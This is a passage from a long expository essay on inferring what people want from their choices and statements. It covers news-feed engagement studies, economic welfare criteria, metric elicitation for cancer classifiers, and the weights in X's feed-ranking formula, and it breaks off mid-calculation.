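Kim and colleagues used two short tasks to measure the gap between the news young Americans want and the posts they engage with. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, with instructions to react instinctively. They then saw eight other posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality posts than to low-quality ones, but did not engage with the high-quality posts significantly more.

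The coins force people to make trade-offs, which simply asking whether they want good journalism would not. But one task asked for a reaction within one minute and the other asked for a judgement without that limit, so some of the gap may come from the time limit and the instructions. The gap would still be relevant to a platform, because people usually scroll quickly, but we can't tell from the study what people would click on if they took their time.

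In interviews, the 20 participants then built a feed from 15 posts for an invented person, such as a young conservative or an undecided 18-year-old. Their feeds resembled an engagement ranking less than randomly ordered feeds did, and put more trustworthy sources at the top. They also mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement ranking did, whereas Milli and colleagues' participants mostly filtered out their opponents. This difference may be because people want more balance for others than for themselves.

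### Steering an algorithm by refusing to click

A user who knows that clicks shape the feed can try to train it by ignoring tempting posts. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how far ahead such a user has to think. In his model, the user's reflective self decides whether to open an item and the impulsive self decides how long to stay. Items of type $a$ keep everyone for longer, but this user gets more out of type $b$. The algorithm maximises viewing time, and many other users do prefer $a$, so it recommends $a$ by default.

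Suppose that $a$ is worth 8 to the user and $b$ is worth 10, and that her discount factor is $\gamma$ per recommendation. If she always accepts $a$, she gets 8 every time, which adds up to $8/(1-\gamma)$. If she refuses it once, she gets nothing now, but the algorithm learns what kind of user she is and recommends $b$ from then on, which adds up to $10\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Refusing is better only if $\gamma$ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which must satisfy

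$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r(b)}{r(b) - r(a)} ,$$

where $r(a)$ and $r(b)$ are the two rewards. Here the user has to plan more than five recommendations ahead. If $a$ were worth 9, she would have to plan more than ten ahead, and if it were worth 2, hardly more than one. The algorithm is hardest to steer away from items that are almost as good as what the user really wants.

A user with a shorter horizon accepts $a$ every time, which suggests that she is happy with it. A user with a longer horizon refuses $a$ even though it is worth 8 to her, and an analyst who assumed that her refusal reflected its value to her would conclude that she thought it worthless.

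A button that takes a little effort to press makes steering easier, because the user can press it to show that she doesn't want more of $a$ and still open $a$ some of the time. If $a$ holds her attention for twice as long as $b$ and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the required horizon falls from 5 to 3.25 recommendations. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. Real users would probably need more patience, since they also have to work out what the algorithm responds to.

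### Whether to trust what people say

A builder who finds behaviour this hard to interpret might prefer to ask users what they want, but people may say they want serious news because they would like to be the sort of person who does. Kim and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by having participants choose for an invented person, though the answers then describe what people think somebody else should see. The Twitter audit suggests that people can be fairly frank about themselves, because the timelines built from their answers kept the attacks on their political opponents. Someone who only wanted to look good would presumably have rejected those attacks, unless they saw nothing wrong with them.

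Economists also worry about cheap talk, statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker and commit them to nothing. Kim and colleagues' participants did not have to use the feeds they had bought with coins. But Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things. Users have a good reason to tell the truth if they expect an answer to improve their own feeds, and less reason if it will mostly affect other people's. If they expect it to have no effect, they have little reason to think about it at all.

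Some people can't say what they want, or can't recognise it. Two participants in Kim and colleagues' study set out to build trustworthy feeds but knew too little about the news sources, and ended up choosing much as an engagement ranking would. This is a reason to ask people about their aims and let the platform find posts that serve them. Relying on clicks instead is unlikely to help much, since people who can't recognise a reliable source in an interview probably won't recognise one while scrolling.

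The charge of paternalism is harder to answer. An exhausted viewer who watches two hours of prank videos may be doing what they want, and a service that shows them documentaries instead is imposing its own view of what they should watch. Kim and colleagues warn that even sliders for qualities such as trustworthiness could push users towards the designers' values. But ranking by clicks isn't neutral either, because it favours the impulsive self when the two selves disagree. Letting users choose their own ranking avoids some of the problem, although someone still has to choose a default for the many people who never open the settings.

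People's statements are not always more high-minded than their behaviour. In a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, ranking by engagement showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. Milli and colleagues found the reverse for political groups, and suggest that people may favour their own political side deliberately and not just on impulse. Asking users what they prefer might therefore not reduce division, even if they answer sincerely.

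When people's choices differ from what they say they want, which is better evidence of their preferences probably depends on what caused the difference. A viewer's later judgement is better evidence if the next video started before they had decided anything, but behaviour is better evidence when someone says they love opera and has never sat through one. A builder can sometimes test a suspected cause by changing it, for instance by turning off autoplay for some users and checking whether their viewing moves closer to what they say they want.

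### Judging welfare when choices conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge people's welfare without deciding which self is the real one. They describe each choice by the options available and the conditions under which the person chose, such as the time of day or which option was the default. These conditions affect what people choose but not what they get. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the conditions.

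Suppose a viewer can watch one episode of a series, three episodes or a prank compilation. They choose one episode when planning the evening at lunchtime, but three at eleven at night with autoplay on. If they never pick the compilation when either of the other options is available, one episode and three episodes are both unambiguously better than the compilation. Their choice between one episode and three changes, so neither is unambiguously better and the rule doesn't rank them.

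The ranking this rule produces never contains a cycle, even if the person's choices do. If A were unambiguously better than B, B than C, and C than A, then a person offered all three could never choose any of them, yet they have to choose something. But the rule leaves some pairs of options unranked, and the more a person's choices conflict, the more pairs it leaves unranked. It also never classifies as a mistake anything the person would choose from the menu under some condition, and that includes the late night.

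To fill the gaps, Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst disregard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood what they were choosing. Their example is an American in Britain who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right. That choice doesn't show that the visitor wanted to be hit. Similarly, if an experiment showed that viewers don't notice the autoplay countdown, an analyst could set aside the choice at eleven at night and conclude that one episode is better than three. But if viewers notice the countdown and care more about the next episode than about tomorrow morning, they haven't misunderstood anything, and the choice still counts. Kleinberg and colleagues' model would rank the lunchtime plan higher in both cases.

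Bernheim and Rangel's approach relies on choices, so a setting counts as evidence but a survey answer with no consequences doesn't. A service could offer viewers a limit on nightly viewing at lunchtime and offer it again at 11 p.m. If viewers accept both times, their choices agree and the service can apply the limit. For those who accept it at lunchtime but refuse it at night, the service has to find evidence of a misunderstanding or decide for itself which choice to respect.

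## Choosing a classifier's metric by asking for comparisons

A doctor choosing cancer-detection software usually has time to think, so she is less likely to act on impulse than someone scrolling through videos. But she may still not know how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm. Hiranandani and colleagues introduced metric elicitation, a method that infers this by repeatedly asking her which of two classifiers is better.

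### From a metric to a threshold

Suppose that software examines 1,000 patients, half of whom have cancer, and has this confusion matrix:

| | Software flags the patient | Software clears the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Has cancer | 469 true positives | 31 false negatives |
| Healthy | 281 false positives | 219 true negatives |

Dividing each number by 1,000 gives the shares TP, FN, FP and TN. A linear metric gives each of them a value and adds up the results:

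$$a_{11}\,TP + a_{10}\,FN + a_{01}\,FP + a_{00}\,TN .$$

These four values contain more information than anyone needs to choose between classifiers. If $\zeta$ is the share of patients with cancer, then $FN = \zeta - TP$ and $FP = 1 - \zeta - TN$, because every patient with cancer is either found or missed and every healthy patient is either cleared or flagged. Substituting these gives

$$m_{11}\,TP + m_{00}\,TN + m_0 ,$$

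where $m_{11} = a_{11} - a_{10}$ is how much better it is to find a cancer than to miss it, and $m_{00} = a_{00} - a_{01}$ is how much better it is to clear a healthy person than to alarm them. The constant $m_0 = a_{10}\zeta + a_{01}(1-\zeta)$ is the same for every classifier tested on these patients, so dropping it can't change which one scores higher. (It would matter to someone comparing two clinics with different shares of sick patients.) Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change the order either. Only the ratio of $m_{11}$ to $m_{00}$ is left to learn.

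This ratio also determines when the software should flag somebody. If a patient has cancer with probability $\eta$, flagging them is worth $m_{11}\eta$ on average and clearing them is worth $m_{00}(1-\eta)$. Flagging is at least as good when

$$\eta \ge \frac{m_{00}}{m_{11} + m_{00}} .$$

If a missed cancer counts four times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is $1/(4+1)$, or 20%. If it counts eleven times as much, as in the British screening survey, the threshold is about 8%. The rule assumes that the software's risk estimates are accurate, meaning that about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk have cancer.

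### Finding the threshold with comparisons

Each classifier is a point on a graph with TP on one axis and TN on the other. A clinic could choose between two classifiers at random for each patient, and by adjusting the odds it could reach any point on the line between them. The set of achievable points is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members. Its upper edge consists of classifiers that flag everyone whose risk is above some threshold, because for any given number of flags, flagging the patients at highest risk finds the most cancers. If a doctor values both kinds of correct answer, her favourite classifier will always be on this edge.

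Her score has a single peak along the edge. If the clinic raises its threshold slightly above $t$, each patient it stops flagging has a risk of about $t$, so on average the score gains $m_{00}(1-t)$ and loses $m_{11}t$ for each one. As $t$ rises, the gain shrinks and the loss grows, so the score can switch from rising to falling only once, at the threshold in the formula above. Hiranandani and colleagues assume that there are patients at every level of risk, so the score has no flat stretches, and that no large group shares exactly the same risk, so it has no jumps.

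The table shows how this works when risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last column gives the harm as judged by a doctor who considers one missed cancer as bad as four false alarms.

| Threshold | Missed cancers | False alarms | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 31 | 281 | 406 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 125 | 625 |
| 0.75 | 281 | 31 | 1,156 |
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 2,000 |

The researcher doesn't know the last column, but can find its lowest point by asking for comparisons:

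1. Start with the interval of thresholds from 0 to 1.
2. Divide it into four equal parts. This gives five thresholds, including the two ends.
3. Show the doctor the confusion matrices for each neighbouring pair of thresholds, and ask which she prefers. This takes four comparisons.
4. If her favourite is one of the two lowest thresholds, keep the lower half of the interval. If it is the middle one, keep the middle half. If it is one of the two highest, keep the upper half.
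5. Repeat until the interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance, and take its midpoint.

In the first round, the doctor prefers 0.25 to both 0 and 0.5, so the researcher keeps the interval from 0 to 0.5. The next rounds narrow it to 0.125–0.375, 0.125–0.25, 0.156–0.219 and 0.188–0.219. The midpoint is about 0.203, which means that a missed cancer counts 3.9 times as much as a false alarm. (The original version of the method searches over an angle that stands for the two weights, but the steps are the same.)

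With a tolerance of 0.05, the search takes five halvings, or at most twenty comparisons, because $1/32 \approx 0.031$ is the first width below 0.05. A tolerance ten times as strict takes only three more halvings, or twelve more comparisons. The number of comparisons grows like $\log(1/\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance, and Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate. Each answer has two possible values, so $n$ answers can distinguish at most $2^n$ cases, and picking out one of twenty intervals of width 0.05 takes at least five answers.

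The search can work with fewer than four comparisons per round. Hiranandani (2021), in *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications*, notes that three are enough, and if the doctor never makes a mistake, comparing the middle threshold with its two neighbours is enough to choose the right half. The extra comparisons can still help check whether a linear metric fits the doctor's answers. None fits if she prefers both 0 and 0.5 to 0.25, because her preferences then have two peaks. When this happens, the published algorithm continues in a default direction, so anyone who uses it should record such answers.

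The doctor's mistakes can change the result a great deal. Hiranandani and colleagues allow for wrong answers when two classifiers score nearly the same, and prove that the resulting error in the weights grows no faster than the square root of the largest difference in score the doctor can misjudge. The square root appears because scores hardly change near the peak. For example, the doctor's harm is 425 at a threshold of 0.3, compared with 400 at her ideal threshold of 0.2. If she can't tell these apart, the search could return a ratio of 2.3 instead of 4. Using the wrong ratio would add little harm for these patients but could add more for others.

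Their guarantee doesn't cover a careless answer to an easy question. If the doctor picks 0.5 over 0.25 by mistake in the first round, the search moves to the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 and can never return to 0.2. Even if she answers everything else correctly, the search ends with a ratio of about 2.8. Fitting a model of noisy choices to all the answers together would let later answers correct the mistake.

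Small datasets also make the method less accurate, because the achievable confusion matrices then change in steps and the best one may not be close enough to the true peak. Hiranandani and colleagues tested the method with simulated experts whose metrics they knew. On a breast cancer dataset with 569 cases, the search missed the true metric by more than 0.11 radians (about six degrees) in 7% or 43% of trials, depending on the settings of the model that estimated the risks. On a dataset with 19,020 cases, it missed by that much in 0% or 7% of trials.

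### Ten people and a breast cancer dataset

*Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* reports the first test with real people. The researchers trained a model on half of a dataset of 699 breast tumours, about 35% of them malignant, and used the other half to calculate confusion matrices. Ten people aged 25 to 28 then compared pairs of these matrices on a website, which showed the results for 100 patients as a flow chart and a bar chart. Only two reported any knowledge of healthcare. The researchers ran the search with a tolerance of 0.05, then asked participants fifteen more questions to test the result, without telling them that anything had changed.

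For three participants, the search produced the metric

$$0.125\,TN + 0.875\,TP .$$

Correcting a missed cancer raises this score seven times as much as correcting a false alarm. This ratio was about 6 for three more participants, about 2 for two others, and 31 for another two.

The search estimates high ratios much less precisely than low ones. Five halvings leave an interval of thresholds 0.031 wide, which covers ratios from about 6 to 8 around a threshold of 0.125, but from about 20 to 63 around a threshold of 0.031. A researcher who expects people to care mostly about missed cancers should therefore use a stricter tolerance or search over the logarithm of the ratio.

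The elicited metrics agreed with participants' answers to the test questions between 73% and 100% of the time, and 91% on average. The researchers say they can't tell how good this is without a baseline. A rough calculation suggests that the test was too easy. Hiranandani explains that the test pairs were random points from a circle in the middle of the graph. Two metrics disagree on a share of such pairs equal to the angle between their weights divided by 180 degrees. A rule of always choosing the classifier with fewer missed cancers would agree with the seven-to-one metric about 95% of the time, and ordinary accuracy, which counts both errors equally, would agree about 80% of the time. Metrics with ratios of 7 and 31 would disagree on only about one question in thirty. High agreement therefore shows that participants cared more about missed cancers, but it is weak evidence that the search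 found the right ratio.

After the task, all ten participants said a missed cancer was worse than a false alarm, but none could say with full confidence how much worse. They found it hardest to choose when one classifier missed fewer cancers and the other raised fewer false alarms, or when the numbers were very close. Some wanted to know the stage of the cancers, or the financial cost of a false alarm and the distress it caused. Others wanted percentages, such as the share of cancers each classifier missed.

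The display may also have influenced the ratios. With only 100 patients, rounding can make two classifiers appear to miss the same number of cancers when they don't. Someone who cared only about missed cancers would then choose the one with fewer false alarms, and the search would produce a finite ratio because of the rounding. Hiranandani recommends showing results for more patients, such as 10,000, which would make this less likely.

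### Metrics with more parts

Some common metrics are not weighted sums. The F1 measure, for example, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} ,$$

so the value of finding one more cancer depends on how many the classifier has already found and how many false alarms it raises. A single search can't distinguish a doctor who uses F1 from one with a linear metric. With the evenly spread risks in the earlier example, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.38, where a doctor who counts a missed cancer as 1.6 false alarms would also end up. But the two doctors may choose different thresholds in another clinic, because the best threshold for F1 is always half the highest achievable F1, which varies between populations.

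Hiranandani and colleagues solve this with a second search, this time for the worst classifier. Under a linear metric, the worst classifier is the best one with all its answers reversed, but F1 is lowest for a classifier that finds no cancers. Each search gives a set of equations for the unknown weights. A computer then tries many possible weights and keeps those that come closest to satisfying both sets, which requires no more questions. The second search doubles the number of comparisons to forty. Its twenty comparisons are between classifiers that flag the patients least likely to have cancer, which doctors may find hard to take seriously. In tests with simulated experts on the larger dataset, the recovered metric correctly identified the best classifier in four of six cases.

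A classifier may also have to choose among several diagnoses. If the doctor cares only about how often it gets each diagnosis right, Hiranandani's method needs one search for each diagnosis after the first. In each search, the doctor compares classifiers that predict only two of the diagnoses, and the method infers the ratio of their weights from her answers. If she also cares which wrong diagnosis a patient receives, each kind of error needs its own weight, and there are six kinds with three diagnoses and twenty with five. The search then adjusts one weight at a time and has to go through them repeatedly.

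Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, add a penalty for treating groups differently. Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers in women and 20% in men, and raises false alarms for 15% of healthy people in both groups. The penalty is then a weight times the gap of 10 percentage points in missed cancers, plus another weight times the gap of zero in false alarms. A number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the penalty counts relative to the overall errors. The questions come in three parts:

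1. The researcher shows classifiers with the same error rates for every group. The penalty is then zero, so the answers reveal the costs of the errors.
2. The researcher gives one group a classifier that treats everyone in it alike, such as by flagging them all, and varies the other group's classifier. This fixes which group has the higher rate of each error, so the penalty behaves like a weighted sum. Two searches for each pair of groups reveal its weights.
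3. One last search finds $\lambda$.

The second part requires people to compare systems that no hospital would consider, such as one that flags every man. The tests used only simulated experts who answered exactly according to the formula, so they show that the procedure recovers a metric of this form when a person has one, but not whether people think about fairness in this way. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) extends the method to penalties that grow with the square of the gap, so that a gap of 20 points counts four times as much as a gap of 10.

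In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) add features of the classifier itself, such as its price or response time, to the metric. Each feature needs one more search, in which people trade it against accuracy on one diagnosis. With a tolerance of 0.001, their simulated tests took 120 comparisons for two diagnoses and two added features, and 200 for three of each. The researcher has to know how much accuracy is available at each price, and their tests used an assumed curve. The method also assumes that each extra second of waiting is equally bad, which may not be true in an emergency.

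The table compares the number of questions needed at a tolerance of 0.05, with four comparisons for each halving. The figures for a weight for each kind of error are based on four passes through the weights, as in the fairness experiments.

| Metric | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Weights for true positives and true negatives | 20 |
| F-measure | 40 |
| Three diagnoses, one weight each | 40 |
| Three diagnoses, one weight per kind of error | 400 |
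| Two diagnoses, with a fairness penalty for two groups | 80 |
| Three diagnoses, with a fairness penalty for three groups | 2,820 |
| Each added cost or delay | 20 more |

The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of weights, which is efficient in theory. But hardly any doctor would answer 2,820 questions, and those who did would probably get careless.

### Classifiers that return several labels

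Some classifiers can give more than one label when they are unsure, such as "shirt or coat" for a photograph. Longer answers are more likely to include the right label but less useful. Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, describe a way to measure how people weigh these against each other. They score an answer with $n$ labels as

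$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\theta + \frac{1-\theta}{n}\right)$$

if it includes the right one, and zero otherwise. A correct single label always scores 1. A correct pair scores $(1+\theta)/4$, which rises from 0.5 when $\theta$ is 1 to 1 when $\theta$ is 3.

The search for $\theta$ also works by halving. At the midpoint, where $\theta$ is 2, a correct pair is worth 0.75. Suppose a precise classifier is right 80% of the time, and a cautious one gives a correct single label 65% of the time and a correct pair 20% of the time. The two then score the same, since $0.65 + 0.2 \times 0.75 = 0.8$. Someone who prefers the cautious classifier must have a $\theta$ above 2.

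Non-experts may struggle to compare such percentages, so Lopes de Souza and colleagues show them real examples instead. An algorithm draws cases at random and keeps those that bring the two classifiers' scores closer to a tie at the midpoint. The user sees these cases with both classifiers' answers and says which classifier is better. In tests on six datasets with a simulated user, no comparison needed more than 12 cases, and five comparisons needed between 32 and 42 cases in total.

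Real examples are easier to understand, but choices between them can reflect preferences that the formula ignores. Lopes de Souza and colleagues point out that someone shown a picture of a car might prefer an answer that lists three vehicles to the shorter answer "car or animal". The formula would count this as a preference for longer answers, when the user may just want the labels to make sense together. Nobody has yet tried the procedure with real users.

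### What a confusion matrix leaves out

All these methods assume that people understand what they are comparing. Hiranandani cites earlier research by Shen and colleagues, who found that people without training struggled with both the terms and the layout of a confusion matrix. Their flow chart was the most popular alternative, but some participants in the cancer study still misread it. Those who knew some machine learning tended to take "labelled as high risk" to mean that the patient really had cancer, because in their field a label is usually the true answer. Questions about probabilities were also difficult, perhaps because the chart started from the software's predictions, while the questions started from whether the patient had cancer. A person who misreads the chart consistently will still give answers with a single peak, so the search will finish normally and report a wrong ratio.

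A confusion matrix also doesn't show which patients a classifier gets wrong. Suppose two classifiers each miss ten cancers and raise 300 false alarms, but one misses slow-growing tumours in elderly patients and the other misses aggressive tumours in young ones. Most doctors would care a great deal about this difference, but any metric calculated from the confusion matrix would score the two equally. The participants who asked about the stage of the cancers had noticed this problem. A researcher could treat aggressive and slow-growing tumours as separate diagnoses, but would then have to ask more questions. Fairness penalties help only with groups that somebody has defined in advance.

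The person answering may also not bear the consequences. Bhateja and colleagues give the example of a doctor who wants fast software in order to treat more patients, while each patient would rather wait for a more accurate answer. An employee with a deadline may choose an expensive model that the firm has to pay for. People might even use the procedure to blame an algorithm for a trade-off they chose themselves. Bhateja and colleagues recommend holding a compulsory workshop about the other people affected and explaining to those people how the procedure works. A workshop might help a doctor who hasn't thought about waiting patients, but it wouldn't change the incentives of the employee with a deadline. A hospital could put the same questions to patients instead, but it would then need a rule for combining their answers.

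### Comparing classifiers or stating the costs

The alternative is to ask for the number directly: "How many false alarms would you accept to avoid one missed cancer?" This takes one question instead of twenty and doesn't need a dataset. A doctor can also name the lowest risk of cancer at which they would want a biopsy, and the threshold formula turns the answer into a ratio.

Participants in the cancer study agreed that comparing classifiers was easier than naming a ratio. That is a good reason to use comparisons, but it doesn't show that they give better answers, because the researchers didn't measure how well a stated ratio would have predicted the same choices. They recommend that future studies ask people to guess the ratio and use those guesses as a baseline. Hiranandani and colleagues criticise an earlier method for asking about ratios directly, which they say can be difficult in practice,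 but their experiments don't compare the two approaches with real people.

Comparisons are probably most useful to people who know the consequences well but don't usually think about them as numbers, such as experienced radiologists. Stating costs makes more sense when someone can measure them independently, as when a bank knows how much it loses on an average fraudulent payment. Stated costs also give other people a figure to dispute, and comparisons can too if the researcher shows participants the resulting ratio and asks whether they accept it.

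A builder can use both methods and test them against each other, preferably on questions where they predict different answers. Suppose a doctor says a missed cancer is eleven times as bad as a false alarm, but her comparisons imply a ratio of seven. The builder could ask her to choose between a classifier with 10 missed cancers and 300 false alarms and one with 20 missed cancers and 200 false alarms. She should pick the first if her ratio is eleven and the second if it is seven.

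## Weighing clicks, likes and other behaviour in a recommender's objective

A doctor choosing cancer software has one exchange rate to settle, between missed cancers and false alarms. A recommender needs dozens, because a viewer can like a post, reply to it, share it, mute its author or scroll past. The usual approach is to predict how likely the viewer is to do each of these things and rank posts by a weighted sum of the predictions:

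$$\text{score} = w_{\text{like}}\,P(\text{like}) + w_{\text{reply}}\,P(\text{reply}) + \dots + w_{\text{block}}\,P(\text{block}) .$$

X ranks its main feed this way. It published the weights in August 2026, and Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. Mick gives the values in the code from early December.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
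| Copies the link | 20 | 20 |
| Replies to a post by someone they follow, who follows them back | 20 | 20 |
| Sends the post in a private message | 5 | 5 |
| Follows the author | 4 | 4 |
| Likes | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Clicks on the post | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Blocks the author | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Marks the post "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mutes the author | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reports the post | −234 | −234 |

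In August the weight for other replies was 5. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the August code, the extra 15 points apply only to original posts.

Small changes in these numbers can change what people see. Suppose that two friends of a viewer each post something, one a recipe and the other an angry argument:

| | Recipe | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 10% | 4% |
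| Chance of a reply | 0.25% | 0.7% |
| Chance of "not interested" | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Score with August weights | 0.057 | 0.074 |
| Score with December weights | 0.065 | 0.057 |

The argument ranks above the recipe in August and below it in December. Neither the higher weight for likes nor the higher penalty would have reversed the order by itself.

### Where the weights come from

According to Antipov, the weights in X's formula multiply the chance that a particular viewer will like or report a post, and the number of reports the post has already received doesn't enter the formula. X's developers added an explanation to the code after many people concluded from the published weights that one report cancels 468 likes, because 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. Reports are also more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so on average the report term subtracts less than half as much as the like term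 adds.

The weights therefore reflect both how common an action is and how much X values it. Copying a link has forty times the weight of a like, but if people copy links a fortieth as often as they like posts, the two actions contribute equally to the average score.

Between August and December, by Mick's account, the penalty for "not interested" passed through 47.52, 52.272 and 53.07. Three of the four increases in the penalty were almost exactly 10%, 10% and 5%, which suggests that someone was adjusting it by hand and watching the results rather than estimating it from data.

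The weights also become outdated. In Twitter's 2023 formula, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, whereas in August 2026 an ordinary reply counted as much as five retweets. Product changes can also alter what a behaviour shows about preferences. After Twitter began to play videos automatically, watching one was presumably weaker evidence that somebody wanted to.

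### A hidden variable and an anchor

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli and colleagues propose estimating how strongly each behaviour indicates that a user values an item, instead of choosing weights for the behaviours. They treat whether the user values the item as a hidden yes-or-no variable. The objective is the probability that the user values the item, given everything they did with it.

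To calculate this, the analyst first draws a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. Value has an arrow to nearly every behaviour, and clicking has one to replying because nobody can reply to a tweet without opening it. The analyst also needs an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value is assumed known. For Twitter's notifications about recommended tweets, the researchers chose pressing the "See less often" button, assuming that nobody does this on something they value.

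Suppose this is true, and that users press the button on 10% of the items they don't value. Of 1,000 items that users clicked, 40 got the press and 960 did not. If $N$ of the clicked items were not valued and $Y$ were, then

$$\begin{pmatrix} 960 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 1 \\ 0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} N \\ Y \end{pmatrix} .$$

Inverting the matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} N \\ Y \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 1 & -9 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 960 \\ 40 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 400 \\ 600 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

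so the probability of value given a click is 0.6. The same calculation works for a reply, or for a click followed by a reply and a like.

In general, if users press the button at rate $r_0$ on items they don't value and $r_1$ on items they do, the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1-r_0 & 1-r_1 \\ r_0 & r_1 \end{pmatrix} ,$$

with determinant $r_1 - r_0$. It has an inverse whenever the two rates differ. Milli and colleagues prove that the method identifies the probability of value under three assumptions about the anchor, given the press rates or the data to work them out:

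1. Whatever else a user did, whether they value the item changes the chance that they press the button. Otherwise $r_0 = r_1$ and the presses carry no information.
2. Pressing the button influences no other behaviour. The press rate then depends only on value and on the behaviours with arrows into the button, so the analyst doesn't need a separate rate for every combination of likes, replies and shares.
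3. Once a user has pressed the button, the behaviours with arrows into it provide no further evidence about value. This holds automatically if nobody ever presses it on an item they value.

This estimate depends on the assumed press rate. If users press the button on 5% of unwanted items, the same 40 presses mean that 800 of the clicked items were unwanted, and the probability of value falls from 0.6 to 0.2. A click would then be a bad sign instead of a good one, and nothing in the 1,000 records shows which rate is right. The estimate also assumes that nobody presses the button on items they value. If users press it on 2% of those items, perhaps because they like an account but hear from it too often, a 10% press rate on unwanted items implies a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.6.

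A bad assumption sometimes produces an impossible result. With a rate of 3%, the 40 presses would imply 1,333 unwanted items out of 1,000, and a probability of −0.33. An error that produces a plausible probability, such as 0.2, is harder to notice.

### What Twitter's data implied

Logs don't show how often users press a button on items they don't want, because nobody records which items are unwanted. Milli and colleagues worked out this rate from two sets of old notifications, one that Twitter had sent at random and one that its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones.

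For example, suppose users click on 32% of random notifications and 40% of chosen ones. Out of 2,500 chosen notifications, users click on 1,000. By assumption, 1,250 are unwanted, and users click on 32% of those, which makes 400 unwanted clicks. If 40 clicks led to a press, the press rate after an unwanted click is 10%.

In this calculation, the two click rates alone imply that 600 of the 1,000 clicks were on valued items. The button affects only the estimates for other behaviours, such as replies. The estimate for clicks therefore depends on the assumed shares, and would be 0.67 instead of 0.6 if users valued a fifth of the random notifications. The researchers call this step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm trained to get clicks may get more of them for reasons other than value. The method would then treat clicks as a sign of value because the old algorithm was trained to get them,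 which is the mistake the method was meant to correct.

The researchers applied the method to three days of notifications, covering millions of users, and compared three networks. The first had no arrows between behaviours. The second had an arrow wherever one behaviour was technically required for another. The third, the full network, added arrows to "See less often" from clicking a notification inside the app and from opening it on the phone's home screen. The table shows some of the estimated probabilities of value, before the researchers cut off those below 0.

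| Behaviour | No arrows between behaviours | Two arrows missing | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 |
| Clicked | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Watched a video | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Liked | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Stayed for more than 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |

Before it uses any data on behaviour, the model gives each notification a 0.5 probability of being wanted. If two arrows are missing from its network, a click lowers this to 0.316, as if people clicked mainly on things they didn't want. People often look at a tweet before deciding that they want fewer like it, so they are more likely to press the button that requests fewer after a click. Without the arrows, the network applies the same press rate whether or not the user clicked. That rate is too low for clicked items, so the model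 counts too many of them as unwanted, just as an analyst would by assuming a press rate of 5% when the true rate was 10%.

The full network also learned that how much a long stay indicates value depends on where the user opened the notification, which fixed weights on separate behaviours can't express. If a user opened a notification from their home screen and then spent a long time in the app, the probability of value was 0.906. If they clicked on it inside the app and then stayed a long time, it was 0.641, slightly lower than for a click alone. This makes sense, because the second user was already in the app and might have stayed anyway.

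These results are encouraging but they are thin evidence. Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates formed the pattern they expected, with likes counting for more than clicks, for instance. They had added the two arrows after seeing estimates that looked wrong, so the sensible pattern is less impressive than if they had fixed the network beforehand. They didn't ask users which notifications they had valued, and they report no trial in which Twitter ranked anything by estimated value. (Surveys and trials are among the kinds of evidence that they recommend collecting.)

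The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. Using a positive behaviour such as liking would assume that people value nearly everything they like, but Milli and colleagues point out that Twitter users also liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

### Showing risky items beside popular ones

A yes-or-no variable records whether people value an item but not how much. Clicks have the same limitation, and Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, calculate how much utility users can lose as a result. In their model, a service shows a user two items on each visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items have a utility of 1 for everybody. Niche items have a utility of $(1-p)/p$ for a fraction $p$ of users and −1 for the rest, so their average utility is zero, the same as picking neither. Choices follow the logit model.

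If 10% of users are fans of the niche, it is worth 9 to them. The logit formulas then give these results for a single visit:

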